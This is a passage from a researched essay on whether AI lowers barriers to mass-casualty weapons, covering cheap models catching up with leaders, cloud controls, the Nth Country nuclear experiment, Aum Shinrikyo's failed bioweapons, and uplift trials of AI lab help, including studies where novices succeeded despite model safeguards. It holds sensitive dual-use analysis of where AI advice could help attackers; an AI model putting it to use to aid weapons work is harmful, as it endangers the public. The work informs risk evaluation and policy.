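A leader can also run out of room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then bigger budgets have added almost nothing to that accuracy. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that language models will follow a similar path, with cheap "meek" models approaching the performance of the best.

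They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6× a year, with a meek one that always spends $1,000. Hardware improves 1.4× and algorithms 2.8× a year for both. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. For a model trained with C operations, it is

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute removes only about 30 per cent of the rest. Both developers start with a removable error of 0.85. With these numbers, the leader's advantage grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run. In the twentieth it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, about what the world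 produces in a year, so its spending must slow well before then, which would only help the meek developer catch up.

The argument is weaker for capabilities than for loss. A model that has mastered arithmetic is better at predicting only a few words than one that hasn't, so a small difference in loss can hide an important difference in skill. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that every developer trains on the same fixed body of human text. Developers now train models by trial and error and on text that other models have written, and the paper leaves open whether convergence would still occur.

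The evidence so far is mixed. On a broad knowledge test, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly closed much of the gap with the best model at any price. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They call the data inconclusive.

### Fixed and relative dangers

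A later paper by the same three researchers and two others, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that whether cheap models catch up depends on what one measures. Suppose two developers' effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. On any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the maximum. On a measure without one, the gap usually lasts. (It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.)

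Two models can converge on one measure but not on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has the same chance with about 693 steps. A difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets the better model do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

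Suppose an attack takes 200 steps. The 99 per cent model would succeed about 13 per cent of the time and the 99.9 per cent model about 82 per cent. A model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per step would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Once followers have the 99.9 per cent model, the leaders' further progress hardly matters to anyone who only wants to carry out this attack.

Followers may take a long time to get that far. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A tenfold reduction would then take roughly 3 million times as much, and followers gaining 3.9× a year would need about 11 years to make up that difference. The estimate covers only pre-training, so later stages of training could shorten the wait.

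A lead in computing power can protect people when it is used to defend them. In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, even if a supercomputer would beat the phone. But a player who is allowed to use the supercomputer would beat the phone too. Similarly, a group that attacks a computer network with last year's model may fail if the network's owner defends it with this year's. Fogelson and colleagues count an attack's speed and its ability to adapt to active defenders among the dangers that may depend on the attacker's strength relative to the defender's.

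The danger from a disease is closer to fixed, because more computing power doesn't by itself strengthen human immune systems. Leaders would have to use their head start to develop vaccines or other defences, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. They point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If a fixed capability is enough for a catastrophe, and training keeps getting cheaper, followers will eventually reach it. Fogelson and colleagues describe restrictions on a rival's computing power in such cases as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling".

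### Running a finished model

To get fast answers from a downloaded model, a group has to fit the weights in its chips' own memory. Users often round each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need three servers, or 24 chips, which leaves about 500 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The 24 chips would cost $600,000, assuming $25,000 per chip. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a single consumer graphics card.

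Renting makes the large model much more affordable. At the earlier assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, so a group that wanted a few weeks of expert advice could get three weeks for about $24,000. Keeping the chips for a year would cost about $420,000.

The number of copies a group can run is a more serious limit. With 24 chips, a group can run one copy of Kimi K3, which can serve several users at once. A company with a million such chips could run about 40,000 copies. A small group therefore couldn't attempt anything that needed tens of thousands of AI workers at once, such as attacking a great many organizations in the same week or quickly designing a better AI. Concentrated computing power prevents this kind of harm far more effectively than it prevents one copy from giving one group expert advice. The limit weakens as models get cheaper to run, but the leaders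 can then run more copies too.

### What rented hardware changes

When a group rents computing power, the provider can also refuse to serve it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and shut down harmful models. They note that Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A cloud company could not cut off a group that used its own servers.

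For these checks to work, nearly all providers would have to apply them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Synergy in ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). But a customer they turn away can try many smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which are growing quickly. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that these "neoclouds" and AI developers together bought 44 per cent of what Nvidia sold to data centres in its latest quarter.

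Providers would also struggle to identify dangerous customers by how much computing power they use. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated that several kinds of AI-assisted fraud and disinformation need less computing power than ordinary work such as transcribing phone calls and predicting protein structures. A limit low enough to stop the criminals would therefore also stop call centres and laboratories. A group seeking advice on a weapon would probably be just as hard to notice, because a few hundred long conversations use very little computing power.

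Cloud companies can't monitor a model that runs on somebody's own computer. Gomes cites free programs, including Ollama and LM Studio, that let people run compressed models at home.

### Paying for more attempts

The same model can also achieve more when its user can afford more computing power. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget, the model solved two. Across attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total, it reportedly solved five, at more than $44,000 per solution.

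This favours rich users, but $220,000 is a small sum for a company and within reach of a well-funded cult or criminal organization, so it is a serious obstacle mainly for individuals. Using more compute to run a model can even help followers, because a weaker model that works for longer can sometimes match a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues use a model of this trade-off in which performance stays the same when training compute is halved and the compute used to produce answers is doubled.

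Extra attempts are most useful when someone can tell which one succeeded. Mathematicians can check a proof, so 99 failed attempts don't matter if the hundredth works. A group that asked for a hundred plans for a weapon would have no comparable way to find the good one, and testing each would take time, money and materials. Fogelson and colleagues report that repeated attempts usually bring diminishing returns even when checking is easy.

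### How quickly large models shrink

The obstacles to running a large model matter less if a smaller one can soon match its abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier, which suggests that this happens. People who could run the smaller model on their own hardware would also not need to rent computing power, so cloud companies could not stop them by refusing service.

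Puri examined more than 5,000 open models, using their average score on six benchmarks. In one year, the model size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold. If the same rate applied to the largest models, an ability that now takes 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 28 billion in two years, few enough to fit on a consumer graphics card. If the size needed fell only about threefold a year, this would take four years.

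Extending the trend to AGI is speculative. The best model in Puri's sample scored only 52 per cent, so the figures describe how quickly models with middling abilities are getting smaller. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned small models to these tests. A small model has less room to store rare facts. Missing them may barely change a broad average score, but it could matter a great deal in specialized scientific work. The model can look facts up, but only if they are available and it can recognize which ones are relevant.

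Prices have also fallen. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the cost of getting answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if running costs fall tenfold, a user can run a model ten times as large for the same money. A developer who balances size and data in the usual way would train that larger model with about 100 times as much compute. The user benefits from the extra training without paying for it, provided someone publishes the model or sells access to it.

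Some crimes already need no scarce hardware. Puri took real cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and fake images, and measured how much computing power small models would need to produce the text, sound and pictures involved. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, would have met even the highest estimates, and anyone could buy them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters were good enough, which other studies support for persuasive text and fake voices. But criminals can use the model's output directly in all these crimes, whereas a plan for a physical weapon is useless until somebody builds it.

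## Why knowledge alone has not produced mass-casualty weapons

In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tested how far someone could get toward a nuclear bomb using published information. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. His forecast depended partly on whether a country could design a bomb without access to secret information.

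### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb for an imaginary small country. It chose them because they were ignorant of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

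According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists were allowed to use only open literature and unclassified technical help, including the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three years of part-time work, or about three person-years. The physicists chose to design a plutonium bomb because it offered better prospects for later weapons and a more interesting problem, though they admitted that a uranium bomb would have taken much less time. After their final briefing, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was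 too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

The success is hard to check because much of the report is still secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report includes a critique by two scientists whose more detailed calculations conflicted with the design in some respects. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project scientists had not known.

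### The cost of the material

The design was a tiny part of what the imaginary country would have needed. An AI that produced the whole design for free would have saved the country three years of one physicist's salary. To produce the plutonium, the country would still have had to build a 200-megawatt reactor and several processing plants, which the laboratory's report estimated would cost about $60 million, or nearly $600 million in today's money. Running them would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

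The planned factories could have made five to ten bombs a year. Bostrom's scenario involves hundreds of ruined cities, and even at ten bombs a year, making 300 would have taken 30 years. The shortage of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) therefore limits how many bombs a country can make as well as who can make one.

The industry is also hard to hide. The equipment is expensive and specialised, so governments can restrict its sale and watch for signs of its use. South Africa's nuclear programme was small and secret, but American intelligence still followed it in reasonable detail. Even buying the equipment doesn't guarantee success. Libya bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges on the black market, but they stayed in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them, according to the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

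A group that stole or bought finished material could skip all this. Selden, who later made a career in weapons development, said after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that terrorists could certainly build a bomb if they had great technical skill and a lot of resources. A good AI adviser would make stolen material more dangerous, because more of the people who might get it would know how to make a bomb from it.

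### Skills that nobody has written down

Frank thought people after the war were wrong to believe that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If every designer retired and died without training a successor, the physics textbooks would survive but much of the skill would be lost. A country that later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention, so in a limited sense the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons.

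The evidence comes from history and from interviews with American designers. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about the research, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

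These delays are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than they seem, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, which makes it hard to tell how much time a lack of skill added. Both eventually succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb reasonably quickly. The need for tacit knowledge probably slowed states down by some years, but the shortage of fissile material better explains why no terrorist group has ever had a bomb.

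### Organization and skill in biological programmes

Skill matters more for biological weapons, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that developing these weapons is slow and expensive, and that the results rarely match the investment. She studied the American and Soviet programmes and the smaller secret ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. In her view, only the Americans and Soviets succeeded, and their success was limited.

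In the Hear This Idea interview, she says American weapons scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. A Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s took about five years to learn the work, even though it employed leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. Expertise in civilian biology shortened the learning but didn't make it unnecessary.

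She uses a harmless example from physics to show how small the missing piece of knowledge can be. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. Both sides hung the sapphire from a greased thread. In the 1990s, a visiting Russian showed a British laboratory that he greased the thread with oil from his skin instead of the animal grease the British had used. Even after seeing this, the British team needed about a year to match the Soviet results.

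People pass on these skills by working side by side for months, which is difficult in a secret programme. To avoid detection, managers divide the work so that few people know what the others are doing, and a scientist with a problem may never learn that a colleague has solved it. Managers also choose staff for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal members of the ruling party, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

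In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans praises the book but objects that it never defines success. An army needs a weapon that it can aim, that has predictable effects and that will spare its own soldiers. Someone who only wants to kill large numbers of people needs none of this, so a programme can fail by military standards and still be very dangerous. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the nearby town.

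Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as the book claims. In the same reviews, Lynn Eden notes that the programme produced hundreds of tons of one agent. It could do so partly because a superpower could absorb enormous waste and draw on a long tradition of research. The book is therefore better evidence that small secret groups will struggle than that bad management protects the world from large states.

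### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best available case of a private group with money, some scientific training and a wish to kill huge numbers of people. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive non-state one discovered so far. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which interviewed former leaders of the cult, including some on death row. The team's findings are in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a 2011 report.

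Shoko Asahara founded the cult as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. He first taught that he and his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. This last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

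Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some of these projects were unrealistic. Members bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and others visited an archive in Serbia to research machines for causing earthquakes. The biological programme was more serious. Its head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he lacked practical experience with the kind of organism he was supposed to grow. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

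From 1990 to 1993, the cult released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo in attempts to cause disease or poisoning. Nobody seems to have become ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks this is most likely because the cult never had a dangerous strain, but that any one of several problems would have been enough to cause the failure. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, infected its own members, and then failed to spread it effectively.

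The way the cult worked made these problems worse. About a dozen people in the inner circle did the key work, which kept it secret but excluded members with useful skills. The leaders also gave money and authority to people with poor scientific judgement, according to the report's summary, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). When police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police knew nothing about them.

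The chemical programme was more successful, and its sarin killed people on several occasions. Danzig explained the difference at the report's launch by saying that someone with the right training can follow a recipe in chemistry, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The attack on the Tokyo subway still killed far fewer people than the cult wanted.

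Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda, by contrast, wrote that his organization had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Aum is a single, strange case. Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from its failures, since the cult persisted through many of them before it succeeded with sarin. A group with the same money and better judgement might have got much further.

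### What an expert adviser could change

Some of Aum's problems came from ignorance, which a tireless expert adviser could have reduced. It could have told the leaders that their material was probably harmless and that their plans for converting it were beyond their abilities. It could have steered them away from earthquake machines and caught mistakes that nobody in the inner circle was qualified to notice.

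Such an adviser would also ease the tradeoff between secrecy and skill. Aum's leaders could gain expertise only by telling more people what they were doing, and any of those people might have gone to the police. A group that runs an AI model on its own hardware can get expert advice without recruiting anyone. Its small size would then matter much less than Aum's did, which was a serious handicap.

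An adviser depends on what its users tell it and on whether they listen. The cult Aum Shinrikyo used one of its products even though mice had shown no ill effects when it was tested on them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had enough power to overrule any expert. A beginner may also leave out the detail that would explain a failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions biologists who say their cells look "happy", a judgement they learn from experience and find hard to explain.

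Other obstacles are physical. The group still has to obtain materials and equipment, and someone has to practise until the work succeeds reliably. Organisms take time to grow, so a failed experiment can waste weeks or months even if the adviser knows at once what went wrong. The work can also attract attention. When Aum's neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples, though nobody analysed them until after the subway attack.

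Even experts can overlook how many obstacles there are. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She asked him to describe the process from beginning to end. At each stage he mentioned another skill or piece of equipment they would need, and he finally admitted that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

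An adviser could make a group far more likely to succeed even if most attempts still failed. Suppose a project has ten difficult, independent steps, and a group has an even chance of completing each one. The group would complete all ten in about one attempt in a thousand. Now suppose an adviser raises the chance to 95 per cent for the six steps that depend mostly on knowledge, but does not help with the four that depend on practice and materials. The chance of completing all ten rises to about 4.6 per cent, which is 47 times higher than before. In the earlier formula for the number of successful attacks, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of capable groups by 47.

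The numbers are invented, and both results would be higher for a real project, because a group can repeat a step that failed, and a group that is good at some steps is probably good at others. If one of the four steps were close to impossible, as producing plutonium is for a small group, the adviser's help with the other steps would hardly change the result.

### Biology has no plutonium

Nuclear history may be too reassuring about biology. A nuclear bomb requires both scarce fissile material and specialized skill. But a group with a small amount of an organism can grow more, and companies openly sell the equipment because it has many peaceful uses. If AI removed the need for expertise, a nuclear project would still be limited by the shortage of fissile material, while a biological one would face no comparable shortage.

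A contagious disease also needs no further supply after its release, whereas each nuclear bomb needs its own material. Bostrom suggests creating a bottleneck by having only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that the nuclear comparison is misleading but draws a different conclusion. In her view, officials learned from nuclear weapons to think of materials as the main obstacle, so when they saw that biological materials were easy to get, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. She argues that the materials themselves make the weapons hard to build, because living organisms, unlike plutonium, change and react to small differences in their surroundings. Experience with one organism also helps little with another, so a group that fails with one and switches has to start learning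 again.

If she is right, the obstacle to biological weapons is high but consists mostly of knowledge and skill, the kind of obstacle AGI would be best at lowering. She doubts that AI can lower it, because new tools create problems that only an experienced user can recognize, and because she thinks a machine can't capture tacit knowledge. She does not claim that AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon.

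The sapphire story only partly supports her argument. Once someone had identified the skin-oil trick, it could be explained in a sentence, and an AI could have passed it on to thousands of people. The year of practice that followed is harder to replace. How much an adviser helps with biology therefore depends on how much of the missing skill can be explained in words rather than learned through long practice.

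The cases in *Barriers to Bioweapons* all date from the twentieth century. Eden asks whether its argument still holds now that gene editing has made some work faster and more precise, and suggests finding out exactly when a new tool requires tacit knowledge and how often it fails. The same questions apply to AI, and the historical cases can't settle them because none of these programmes had an AI adviser.

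## What tests show about AI help with laboratory work

In the past few years, researchers have begun to measure how much an AI adviser helps with laboratory work. They call the increase in someone's chance of completing a harmful task "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the earlier formula, uplift raises s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and can also raise N by making more groups capable.

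Some researchers test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. Others test whether people write better plans when they use a model, and a few test whether people using one can do the work in a laboratory. The studies closest to the real task would provide the most useful evidence, but there is the least of it because these studies take the longest and cost the most.

### Question tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, consists of difficult questions about problems virologists face in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests. The best score on the text-only part of the virology test rose more than fourfold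 between the models of late 2022 and those of April 2025. By then, o3 scored twice as high as the experts. But the experts averaged only about 22 per cent, so o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong.

Open-weight models soon did almost as well on similar questions. James Zhang writes that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology in August 2025, and it scored 1.2 percentage points below o3. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

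In a test like this, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and put them in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that before the model can help. A high score therefore shows that a model could give good advice to someone who knows what to ask, but it is little evidence of how much the model would help a beginner.

Many of the older questions have also become too easy. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risks.

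Newer tests try to imitate the daily work of a laboratory. OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (a wet lab is one where people handle biological or chemical samples) explains that OpenAI did this because older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while real experiments fail and give conflicting results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked them what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers derived from the laboratory's actual decisions.

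The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint but a novice usually couldn't, which suggests that current models help trained people more. However, the test is small and comes from a company looking for partners in this field. Laboratories may also have had good options besides the ones they chose.

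### Planning studies

In a planning study, people work towards a hypothetical goal with or without AI, and experts grade what they write. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results of several such studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) By its account, the early ones found little benefit from AI. In a 2024 exercise with 15 small teams, those with AI did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Anthropic found no significant uplift that year among 30 experts who used its Claude 3 model. Uplift was higher with its 2025 models, at 1.7× for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5× for Claude Opus 4.

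The largest effect was in work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts on some tasks, despite the models' safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports accuracy 4.16 times as high with AI for the 57 novices in what appears to be the same study.

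The tasks and participants changed along with the models, so the apparent steady rise in these figures from nothing to fourfold may not be due to the models alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. Planning studies cover the first two and perhaps some of the third.

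Companies still use planning studies to decide whether to release a model. The AI company Reflection ran one to test whether its model Beam gave novices more help than Moonshot's Kimi K3 in planning a biological weapon. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts used 14 indicators to judge whether a plan could work. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the trial covered only one threat and was too small for a statistically significant result.

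Comparing a new model with one already available measures how much releasing the new model adds to the risk. That is a sensible thing for the company to measure, but a series of such comparisons can be misleading. If each new model gives 20 per cent more help than the last, and every developer considers that increase acceptable, the tenth release will give about six times as much help as the model before the first.

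The biologist Roger Brent and his RAND colleague Greg McKelvey think companies have been too easily reassured by the need for tacit knowledge. In *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that people can put much of the skill into words, and that models available in 2024 could already describe the necessary steps accurately. They also point out that people without formal training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011, have taught themselves dangerous technical work. But making explosives is chemistry, which Danzig considered easier to learn from a recipe than growing bacteria. Brent and McKelvey showed that a model can give good instructions, but not that a novice can follow them.

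### The largest laboratory trial

The laboratory trials published before 2026 were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and another with ten. In the second, people with AI did somewhat better, but there were too few participants for the difference to mean much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The research organization Active Site ran the trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them came from biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

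Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to work with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find the right materials in an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

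| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers found no sign that AI helped with the core sequence, the result they had chosen in advance as the most important. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about three times in four. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants. It met the standard among those who attended nearly every session, but researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance.

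Other results also favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. People with AI were more likely to start a task and make some progress on it, even if they didn't finish.

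Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what careful work looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

### Why the trial leaves room for uplift

So few people completed the core sequence that the main comparison is weak evidence of whether AI helped. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. Taken alone, the figures are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

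Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the same groups. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent.

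The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI helps at all, and a large effect is unlikely. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that there was probably no large effect but some sign of modest help.

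Even the top of the interval, 2.62, is far below the factor of 47 in the earlier invented example of an expert adviser. Multiplying by 1.4 for every step of a long project would be wrong, because the same model gave an uplift of only 1.3× for completing all three core tasks.

The upper limit also applies only to these models and these people. Participants had only eight weeks, with four hours of training in how to use AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, so nearly all the work relied on older models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading AI could do.

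A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that better models might have helped more. Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with a choice of materials and method, which people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method, so 41 per cent of those who had a chance of succeeding did so.

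Much of what looked like a lack of manual skill therefore came from bad choices, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, and more than half would still have failed at the physical work. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

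The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. This fits Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn such skills from written or recorded instructions. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with materials and a working laboratory provided. The tasks were also separate and in some cases simplified, so completing them would not show that someone could run the whole project alone.

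Nobody seems to have completed a newer trial of similar size. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's own laboratory trials as early-stage. The best evidence about novices therefore comes from models more than a year old.

### The limits of uplift studies

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on uplift studies in biology and other fields. An RCT, or randomized controlled trial, assigns people to groups at random, so that differences in the results should come from the treatment. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. The interviewees described several problems that a larger sample would not solve.

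Researchers can't recruit real attackers for these tests, so they use students or professionals, who may be less determined and who stop work at the end of the day. Researchers also have to choose one route to study, and as one interviewee pointed out, finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. An attacker could pick whichever route AI helps with most.

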